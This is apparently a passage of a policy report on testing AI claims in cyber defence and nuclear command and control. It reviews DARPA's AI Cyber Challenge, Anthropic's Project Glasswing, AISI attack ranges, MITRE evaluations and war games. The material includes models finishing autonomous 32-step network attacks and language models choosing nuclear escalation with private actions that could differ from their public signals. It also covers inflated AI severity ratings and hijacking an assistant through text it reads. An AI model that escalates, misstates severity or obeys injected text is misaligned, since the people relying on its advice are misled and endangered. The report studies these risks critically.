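The 30-day rule leaves enough time to rerun stored scenarios automatically, which is one reason the Pentagon wants a harness that can evaluate newly released models. It is probably too short to organise a new trial with duty officers on night shifts. The strategy also requires monthly reports on how quickly each of its seven priority projects, including Agent Network, is deploying its technology, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Managers will feel pressure to shorten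 the tests unless they also have to report how often the new version was wrong.

Fast updates make most sense where mistakes do little harm and staff can quickly undo them. If a new version of a missile-warning system misses a launch, restoring last month's version does not undo that mistake.

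## Claims about cyber defence

A company that says its AI "strengthens cyber defence" may mean that the AI finds flaws in software, fixes them, detects intruders or helps security analysts work faster. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model that is good at finding software flaws may be useless at detecting an intruder who has logged in with a stolen password.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Fair comparator | Independent support by November 2026 |
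|---|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws | Flaws that the software's developers confirm, and a count of the false reports | Existing tools and human reviewers, with the same code and budget | Strong |
| Fixes flaws | Patches that remove the cause, break nothing else and reach users | Patches that the developers write themselves | Partial: good results in a competition, but far fewer patches than flaws in real software |
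| Detects intruders | Attacks caught and false alarms raised on a network like the buyer's | The present product, set to raise no more alerts than staff can handle | Limited: tests against a few chosen attacks |
| Helps analysts | Whether teams with the tool stop more planted attacks, and how soon | Equally experienced teams without it | Weak: a vendor's own trial, on set exercises |

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

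The largest public test of finding and fixing software flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs. They made most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that language models could not have memorised the answers in training.

Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Some tasks covered a whole program, and others only a recent change to the code. A system could earn up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch. It could also assess whether another scanner's report was right, and link findings that concerned the same flaw. Late answers earned fewer points, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs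 from every team, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). The article describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws the teams identified, but 43 out of 54 is 80 per cent. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25 real flaws and say the teams patched 12 of them.

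A buyer of any one system should expect less than these combined totals. The scores are also a poor guide to which system is best at finding flaws. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to stability. Testing one program required about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, though their explanation does not particularly flatter that team's technical ability.

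They also measured how hard the tasks were. Fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs until one makes it fail, found 34 of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Those figures are a better measure of what the language models added than the total of 54, because a buyer can already get fuzzing for free.

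Patches were less reliable than discoveries. The two top-scoring teams got 16 to 21 per cent of their patches wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler AI patching tools on the same flaws. Experts read the patches that passed every automatic check and found that 38 to 46 per cent were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Another made an image program draw the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A buyer therefore has to pay for people to review patches. A fair comparison would also count the mistakes in patches that people write.

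DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the $152 as the cost of each successful submission of any kind. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, which implies about 2,400 successful submissions for far fewer flaws. The same spending comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws that DARPA counts as patched. That may still be cheap, but it leaves out two years of work by the people who built the systems.

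### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own software before attackers did. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Outsiders cannot check that total, because developers normally keep a flaw secret until users have had time to install a fix. The result for the Firefox browser is stronger evidence, because its maker, Mozilla, had little reason to fix flaws that didn't exist. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing the model.

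Anthropic itself also uses Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software. The table gives the totals Anthropic (2026) had published on its dashboard by 2 November.

| Stage | Findings | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Outside firms have reviewed only about one in six |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | Anthropic hired the firms |
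| Judged valid | 6,009 | Some had already been reported, and developers will not fix some others |
| Reported to developers | 5,087 | 3,225 of these went without the outside review |
| Patched | 629 | Users may not have installed the patch |

The firms judged 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be valid. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious. A flaw also counts as valid if it is in code that no attacker can reach, even though fixing it would make nobody safer. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slower, measure of the project's effect.

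By that measure, developers have fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones, or about one in seven. Anthropic said then that most reports were recent, that it had probably failed to count some patches, and that overloaded developers had asked it to slow down. The two counts cover different kinds of flaw and new reports keep arriving, so they don't show that patching has slowed. A ministry that owns its code might do much better, since it doesn't depend on volunteers. Anthropic says business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, but it gives no error rate for those patches.

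Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic's answer is a public ledger of hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a text. Any change to the text would almost certainly change its hash, so when Anthropic later publishes a flaw, anyone can check that the description matches. Buyers of war forecasts could ask for the same kind of record. The ledger does not prove when Anthropic found a flaw, because the dates come from the company's own files.

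Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the ledger about five months into the project. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. The ledger then listed 202 fixed findings and 247 that were withdrawn or duplicates, compared with the 421 patches claimed on the dashboard. Garrity took the withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claimed rate of valid findings. But the withdrawals could also be real flaws that someone else had reported first, which Anthropic counts as valid, so the ledger alone cannot show whether the claimed rate is accurate.

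His comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The outside firms had also lowered the severity ratings of many findings. Of the supposedly serious findings that they and Anthropic had assessed by May, they confirmed only 62 per cent as both real and serious. A buyer offered a count of "critical" flaws should therefore ask who rated them.

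### What the maintainers say

The maintainers who look after a program are best placed to judge an AI's reports of bugs in it. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), he describes a report from Mythos that listed five "confirmed" security flaws. His team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false, and the other was a bug but not a security flaw. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as security flaws, and nearly all of these were real.

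Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but he considers AI code analysis tools in general much better than the older kind. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. He acknowledges that the order of the searches was unfair to Mythos, because the earlier tools had removed the easy bugs. To find out which tool is best, a buyer would have to run them all on the same earlier version of the code and count the confirmed flaws and false reports from each.

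His experience with reports from the public changed during 2026. Curl ended its bug bounty on 1 February because people kept sending in worthless AI-written reports, but these mostly stopped after it reopened a reporting channel in March. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) says that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 per cent described a real security flaw, slightly more than before AI. Each of the others still took time to assess. In his October slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding whether they matter for security.

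Other maintainers report a similar flood. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption, rose from about nine a month to about 70. If each takes four hours to assess, the work has grown from about 36 hours a month to 280, or nearly two full-time jobs. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of enormous duplication because different people find the same flaws with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Google still received so many invalid reports that it stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward programme from 1 October, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* (2026).

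These complaints support the claim that AI finds flaws, since many of the reports are correct. They also suggest how a seller could make the product more useful. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, now requires anyone who reports a flaw to include a working demonstration of it. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. A buyer could write a contract that requires a working demonstration of each flaw and pays per confirmed flaw instead of per finding.

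The duplicates are also worrying, because if several honest researchers find the same flaw with the same tool, an attacker probably can too. An attacker may therefore know about a flaw that a defender has found but not fixed.

### The UK institute's 32-step attack

Companies sometimes offer a model's skill at attack as evidence of its value in defence. Anthropic's update on Glasswing, for example, cited a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI built a cyber range, a simulated company network, on which a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

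In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

| Model | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true success rate |
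|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

The intervals overlap too much for these results to rank the models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and finished nine of 20 attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37 per cent of the time. The institute would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a true success rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent. The newer version also finished a second range that the April version could not, which is separate evidence that it is better. Both versions have the same name, so a buyer who asked only for "the AISI result for Mythos Preview" could get either figure.

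The institute acknowledges that its ranges have no defenders or security monitoring software, and that models are not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The attacker also starts with access to the network. The institute therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The omissions matter even more to someone buying a defence. An attacker can fail repeatedly and needs only one route that works, while a defender has to notice that route among much harmless activity. Axelsson showed how quickly false alarms can make a detector useless when intrusions are rare, but the range doesn't measure false alarms because the model's only job there is to attack. Skill at attack is relevant to searching code for flaws and red-teaming one's own network, but it is very weak evidence that a model can run a security desk.

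A cyber range could still test a defensive product if the testers changed the experiment. They would fill the network with ordinary traffic, run the same attacks with the product on and off, and compare how many steps the attacker completed and how much legitimate work the product interrupted. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, though its stated purpose for them is to measure attackers' performance.

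### MITRE's evaluations of detection products

MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the best-known public test of products that detect intruders. Its ATT&CK catalogue lists techniques that real attackers have used, such as stealing passwords from a computer's memory. Each year MITRE staff choose one or more known groups of attackers, imitate their techniques on a test network, and record what each participating product detects or blocks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that 12 to 15 people work on these evaluations.

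MITRE publishes the results but doesn't rank the products. It says the results should help each organisation find what suits its needs. This is sensible because the best product depends on the customer. Suppose one product detects 60 of 61 techniques and raises 2,000 alerts a day, while another detects 55 and raises 40 alerts a day. A bank with a large security team might prefer the first, but a small agency could never read 2,000 alerts a day and would be safer with the second. Scores from different years aren't comparable because MITRE imitates different attackers each time.

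Several of the 11 participants in MITRE's 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise evaluation advertised 100 per cent detection or protection in particular categories, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025). Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned after the previous round that a vendor claiming 100 per cent was probably showing only its best results, using settings that no real customer could tolerate, or treating the exercise as a contest.

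MITRE's 2024 round covered 61 techniques, counting each imitated group separately. By the earlier rule for clean trials, even a product that genuinely caught all 61 could miss nearly one in 20 similar techniques. That rule assumes a random sample of what attackers do, but MITRE chose the techniques from known groups. Its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, also says vendors can upgrade their products in preparation. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a product would catch an attacker using new methods. It also doesn't measure false alarms, which MITRE reports separately. In 2024 MITRE began recording how many alerts each product raised.

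The evaluations have also lost many participants. Techzine (2025) counts 30 vendors in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Three of the largest withdrew before the 2025 round. *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* (Selvaraj, 2025), published in June, says that Microsoft wanted to focus its resources on its own security programme and new products. In September, SentinelOne (2025) also said it was prioritising its products. Palo Alto Networks gave a similar reason, and in the same statement advertised "100% technique-level detections" from the previous two rounds.

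Clancy accepted that taking part uses a lot of staff time, and conceded that MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard and had stopped holding the forum where vendors helped to set each year's goals. He planned to revive the forum for 2026. A product manager at another vendor pointed out that the 2024 round had begun to count alerts and that the 2025 round added cloud computing, both of which made good results harder to get. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which skipped 2024 but took part in 2025, said the evaluations had become "vendor theater". Any of these could explain a withdrawal, which is not evidence that a product is bad. But a withdrawal leaves the buyer with no current score for that product from this test, and any earlier score applies to an older version.

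MITRE tests whole products, so its results don't measure what the AI contributes. A product may catch an attack with a simple rule its maker wrote years ago. To isolate the AI's contribution, a buyer could run the product on its own network for a month, with a red team making planned intrusions, and then repeat the trial with the AI features switched off. If the two results are the same, the AI is not worth an extra fee.

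### Assistants for analysts

Security analysts read alerts, investigate them and decide how to respond. Several companies sell language models that summarise alerts and suggest the next step. Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its assistant, Security Copilot, and reported in 2024 that experienced analysts were 22 per cent faster and 7 per cent more accurate with it. Random assignment makes this better evidence than customer testimonials, and measuring accuracy as well as speed would have shown if analysts were working faster but making more mistakes. But Microsoft was testing a product it sells, and the analysts were working through set exercises. The trial did not measure whether organisations that use the assistant have fewer or shorter break-ins.

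Saving time on each alert can improve security if a team has more alerts than it can read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team receives 1,000 alerts a day, has time to read 400 and recognises 90 per cent of the real attacks among those it reads. If real attacks are spread evenly among the alerts, the team catches 36 per cent of them. An assistant that cuts the time per alert by 22 per cent lets the team read about 513 alerts and catch 46 per cent of attacks. But if the analysts start to accept the assistant's summaries without checking, and their accuracy on real attacks falls to 70 per cent, the team again catches 36 per cent, even though the vendor could still truthfully advertise the time saved.

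A government could run a more useful trial itself. It would randomly assign the assistant to some shifts and, over several months, have a red team plant the same mix of attacks in shifts with and without it. Testers would measure how many attacks were stopped in each kind of shift, how long the attackers had inside the network, and how often analysts cut off an innocent user. In some attacks, the red team should also try to hijack the assistant through the file names and messages it reads.

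## Claims about nuclear command and control

Public evidence is thinnest for AI in nuclear command, where mistakes could do the most harm. Officials describe in general terms what they hope AI will do there, and most of what they have bought or tested is secret.

### What US Strategic Command has said

In 2026 War on the Rocks asked the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp to revisit their article on AI and nuclear stability from two years earlier. They judged that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis, other military operations and office work, though they saw some progress, for example in NC3 cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* says that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas including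 early-warning sensors and may spread to decision-support tools, but it doesn't name any of these systems.

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) directs American nuclear forces. Its commander in 2024, General Anthony Cotton, told a conference that STRATCOM was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise NC3. He said that AI could improve decisions and speed up data-sharing with allies, but that researchers had to identify the unintended ways it could affect nuclear decisions. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, took command in December 2025. Before then, he used almost the same phrase about modernisation in a written answer in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, but that answer didn't mention AI.

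Correll has since been more specific. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he thinks AI can help leaders spot patterns they may have missed, and can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would. He also said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, and that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in using new technologies. These statements describe what AI is meant to do and include no error rates that a buyer could check.

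Some of the secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew exactly how the warning software worked could try to hide an attack from it or set off a false alarm. The lack of public results also doesn't prove that nobody has run tests. Correll listed certification and "comprehensive end-to-end testing" of the missile-warning system among the duties he would oversee.

STRATCOM's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) Opportunity* (2026), a notice dated 4 March, invited businesses to join an NC3 Innovation Alliance. The invitation also covered universities and other research bodies, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. In July one participant, the Nebraska Defense Research Corporation, said it was "proud to be part of" the initiative and listed AI, cybersecurity and software assurance among its topics (*a new collaboration for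 innovation*, 2026). Under a CRADA, a government laboratory and a company can share staff, facilities and results, but the government doesn't pay the company. Membership therefore shows that a company is doing research with STRATCOM, not that its product works or that anyone has bought it.

### Five jobs, from easiest to hardest to test

The table lists typical promises for each job, whether or not a product exists.

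| Job | Typical promise | Data for a test | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network security and maintenance | Finds intruders and failing parts sooner | Real logs and repair records, and planted intrusions | Leave an intruder in place, or cut off a working link |
| Message handling | Sorts and condenses reports faster | Exercise messages with known correct handling | Hide the one report that contradicts the rest |
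| Sensor fusion and warning | Recognises attacks sooner, with fewer false alarms | Real launches and false alarms, but only simulated attacks | Report an attack that isn't happening, or miss one that is |
| Planning | Prepares more options in less time | Calculations that present planners can check | Give leaders an option that fails |
| Advice to leaders | Improves judgement in a crisis | War games about invented crises | Push a leader towards escalation, or into waiting too long |

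Maintenance claims are the easiest to test because parts fail often enough to provide data. A buyer can withhold last year's failure records from the product, have it predict the failures, and compare its predictions with the current repair schedule. A mistake usually means replacing a good part or relying on a backup for a while.

A red team can test a network security product by planting intrusions in a copy of the network. Correll wrote that NC3 cybersecurity had made "tremendous strides" in two years, thanks partly to money from Congress, but he gave no measurements. Results from commercial networks may not carry over to NC3, where much of the equipment is decades old. The buyer also has to decide whether the product may act on its own findings. If it can disconnect a suspicious computer, an enemy who learns what triggers it could make it cut a warning link just before an attack. It is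 safer if the product only raises alerts and people decide what to disconnect.

Message handling includes sending orders and summarizing incoming reports. An order to nuclear forces is a short message in a fixed format, and every character has to arrive unchanged. Ordinary software can deliver it exactly, so a language model would add risk for no benefit. Summarizing hundreds of incoming reports is a better use for a model. Testers could write sets of reports in which one contradicts the others, and count how often the summary omits the contradicting report. By the earlier rule for trials with no failures, showing that this happens less than once in 1,000 sets would take about 3,000 sets with no omissions.

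Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one picture. US Space Command runs the warning sensors and the system that combines their data, while STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system, so a vendor may have to satisfy both. Correll supports adding "non-traditional" sensors to make warnings more accurate. Their effect on accuracy depends on how the software combines their data. If ten sensors each raise one false alarm a year and any one can trigger a warning, officers will get ten false warnings a year.

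### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

It is fair to ask a seller of warning software how the software would have handled the best-known false alarms of the Cold War, each of which had a different cause.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a large Soviet missile strike because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes, but fighters had already taken off. A classifier trained on simulated attacks would probably have assigned a very high probability to an attack, because the data described one. To classify the event correctly, the software would have needed information about where the data came from.

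On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed submarine-launched missiles approaching. The number kept changing, and other headquarters saw different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a faulty computer chip in a communications device. To show that the link was working, the device constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos. An AI aid given only these messages could have flagged the numbers as inconsistent. One that also had the sensor data could have determined that nothing had been launched. But a few lines of ordinary software could also have compared the messages with the sensor data, so a buyer should test an AI aid against both such software and unaided officers.

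On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported this as a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust. To recognise the error, an AI aid would have needed examples of that rare combination of sun, cloud and satellite position, or Petrov's knowledge of how a war would probably begin, which sensors do not record. His reasoning was right in this case but would be dangerous as a fixed rule, because a small attack or an unauthorised launch might also involve only five missiles.

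Passing a replay of all three alarms is weak evidence that a product works, because a language model's training data will have included accounts of them and the model may recognise them. Testers need new cases of the same kinds, such as exercise data in the wrong place, a component that corrupts messages in an unfamiliar way, and a natural event that is not in the training data. They also need to include real attacks, or a product could pass by calling everything a false alarm.

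### What simulated attacks assume

Satellites have recorded many launches, including missile tests, space launches and conventional missile attacks in war. A buyer can use these records to test whether a product detects a launch and predicts where the missile will land. But nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, which could look very different. It might involve hundreds of missiles at once, launches from unexpected places, decoys, and an attempt to blind or hack the sensors first.

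The people who write a simulation must choose all these details, using intelligence about enemy weapons and their own ideas about how an enemy would start a war. If every simulated attack has at least 100 missiles, the classifier may learn that small numbers are harmless. It would then have given the right answer in 1983, but it might also dismiss a single missile launched by a rogue commander.

A buyer can measure some of this dependence by asking a second team to write attacks without seeing the first team's. If the product detects 99 per cent of the first team's attacks and 80 per cent of the second's, the lower figure better indicates how it would handle unexpected attacks. Both teams may, however, share the same wrong belief about the enemy.

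Products marketed as giving warning before a launch, such as Rhombus Power's, have the same problem. They may have real data on military movements but none on preparations that ended in nuclear war.

### Could better warning give leaders more time?

The best argument for using AI in warning systems is that it could make a mistaken launch less likely. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that AI could process large volumes of satellite, radar and other data faster, giving decision-makers more time. Leaders could use a few extra minutes to wait for data from another sensor or call a foreign government.

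A timeline with invented numbers shows how much time software could save. A missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. A satellite reports the launch at minute 2, a radar confirms it at minute 10, and officers finish their assessment at minute 13. The president has to decide by minute 22 for the order to get out in time, which leaves nine minutes. If software cuts the assessment from three minutes to one, the president has 11 minutes, but if the officers then spend two minutes checking the software's answer, the president is back to nine. Software cannot make the radar confirmation come sooner than the missile rises above the radar's horizon.

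The claim that a product helps officers dismiss false alarms faster is more promising and easier to test. Real sensors produce plenty of harmless events, so testers can measure how long officers take to explain each one with and without the product. They would still need simulated attacks to check that the product doesn't also lead officers to dismiss attacks.

Signs of preparation, such as crews moving missiles out of their bases, could give a government days of warning instead of minutes. But if a government responds to a false sign by putting its bombers on alert, the other side may see that as preparation for an attack. The memo also warns that AI that is good at finding another country's nuclear forces could cause an arms race, because that country might doubt that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike.

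### Planning and advice

Today's planners can check the engineering in an AI's draft of a nuclear plan, such as whether each bomber has enough fuel or whether two warheads are timed so closely that one's explosion would destroy the other. Staff write most plans in peacetime and have weeks to find mistakes. No test can establish whether a plan would deter an enemy or end a war on acceptable terms. A vendor that claims its software prepares "better options" should therefore specify whether it means options with fewer engineering mistakes or options more likely to achieve those aims.

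Advice in a crisis is even harder to test because there are no known correct answers to compare it with, so researchers use war games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

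The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game assigned each option a number but presented the options to the models only as words.

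| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to the start line | 0 |
| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Nuclear signalling | 125 |
| Limited nuclear use | 450 |
| Multiple tactical nuclear strikes | 725 |
| Threat against major cities | 850 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1,000 |

The side that chose the higher value generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Any choice from nuclear signalling upwards carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, but half of those 12 ended well before then because one side had won.

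### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Payne reports that 95 per cent of games involved "tactical nuclear use", which he defines as an action with a value of 450 or more. At least one side reached that level at least once in 20 of the 21 games. The figure doesn't measure how often the models chose nuclear weapons on a given turn, or how often a model asked for advice would recommend them. Individual models reached 450 in a smaller share of games, from 64 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 86 per cent for Claude. The paper separately reports that both sides made at least a nuclear signal in 95 per cent of games.

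Counting everything above 450 as nuclear "use" could include a game in which a model threatened cities but fired nothing, because such threats have a value of 850, higher than actual strikes with tactical weapons. The counts also seem to include accidents. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, and the paper's totals assign two to GPT-5.2, although it had chosen lower options that accidents then raised. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

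The prompts and rules encouraged escalation, so a model playing to win would have learned to escalate. In one scenario, the models were told that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations", and in another that backing down would have terrible consequences. A player that escalated further than its rival gained ground, and the rules Payne describes have no penalty for civilian deaths. Threats against cities counted for much less until one of the players had reached the level of tactical nuclear use, which gave players a reason to go that far.

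Payne answers the objection about prompts by pointing out that the models behaved very differently under the same prompts. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. This is good evidence that the prompts did not force escalation, but it doesn't show how much they increased it. To find out, someone would have to run the same games with neutral wording and a heavy penalty for nuclear use.

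The study also had no human players, so it can't establish that the models were more aggressive than people would have been under the same rules, though Payne cites an earlier study of a simulated US-China crisis in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts. The simulated leaders had no staff to argue with. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding, and that newer models may behave differently.

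### What the games show about advice tools

Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His games are more useful as a warning about how to test tools that advise people. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, deploying tactical weapons, to 900, in the range of threats against cities. A headquarters that had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it cautious. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure, the story or both could explain the change. Either would be a reason to test an advice tool with many versions of the same crisis.

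The options a model leaves out also matter. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions in any of the 21 games, even when it was losing. An advice tool with the same pattern might give a president five options, none of them a concession. Testers could ask experienced staff to list the reasonable options in each scenario, then count how many the tool omits.

The models' predictions of each other's moves are closer to something a buyer could score. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the actual move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. A 50-point margin is generous at the bottom of the scale, where a diplomatic protest and a border incursion are less than 50 points apart. Between 6 and 11 per cent of predictions were at least 200 points too low, which would be the most dangerous errors in an adviser.

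### Testing the human in the loop

Sellers and officials often answer worries about AI errors by promising that a human will stay in the loop. This promise is also a performance claim, because it assumes the human will notice when the tool is wrong. People tend to trust automated advice too much, a habit called automation bias. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that such deference can reduce a person from making the decision to watching the AI make it.

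In an experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flying task in which they had to watch several gauges. Some had a usually reliable computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. When it failed to alert them, they responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for the same events among students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

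Trained warning officers might do much better than students because checking with the sensor sites is part of their job, or they might do worse after years of using a tool that had never been wrong. A government can find out only by testing its own officers.

In a hypothetical trial, 120 officers each judge 50 simulated events on night shifts, and a randomly chosen half of the officers have the tool. The tool is right about 48 of the events, raises one false alarm and misses one attack.

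| Events | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on which the tool is right | 90% | 97% |
| One false attack | 85% | 55% |
| One missed attack | 85% | 60% |
| All 50 | 90% | 95% |

The company could truthfully advertise that its tool raises officers' accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent. But nine of the 60 officers without the tool passed on the false attack, compared with 27 of the 60 with it. At that rate, the human in the loop would stop only a little over half of the tool's false alarms. To show that its officers stop at least 95 per cent of them, a government would need a trial in which about 60 officers each faced a false attack and all of them rejected it.

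Even this trial would probably make the tool look safer than it is. The tool was wrong in one event out of 25, which would make officers more suspicious of it than they would be after a year without an error. Testers should therefore repeat the trial with officers who have used the tool for months, and plant the errors without warning. They should also vary how much time the officers have and whether they can see sensor data that hasn't passed through the tool, since an officer who sees only the tool's summary has nothing to check it against.

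### What the law and the US-China statement cover

The official commitments to human control apply to different parts of a nuclear decision. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's commitment covers warning and advice as well as the launch order. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 is a statement of policy that AI must not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons takes "positive human actions". In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

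A faulty warning aid could lead to a nuclear launch without violating any of these texts. If it convinced officers that an attack was under way, and the president believed them and ordered a launch, humans would still have made the decision and carried it out. That would satisfy the US-China statement and the principle quoted from section 1638. Only the 2022 commitment clearly covers the warning itself, and an officer could satisfy it by looking at the screen and agreeing.

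In their War on the Rocks interview, Scharre and Depp called the agreement with China a valuable first step, with much work still to do. Neither country has a way to verify that the other keeps humans in control. Even with access, outside inspectors could not easily verify this, because the same software can be switched from giving advice to acting on it.

### A proposed risk framework

The Federation of American Scientists memo argues that keeping a human in the loop does not address other dangers of AI. It proposes that several defence offices, STRATCOM, DARPA and the agency that maintains US warheads jointly write a standard method for assessing AI for nuclear uses. The method would apply stricter checks to AI for warning and decision support than to AI for work such as modelling how warheads age, where a mistake is less urgent but a badly protected model could still leak weapons data.

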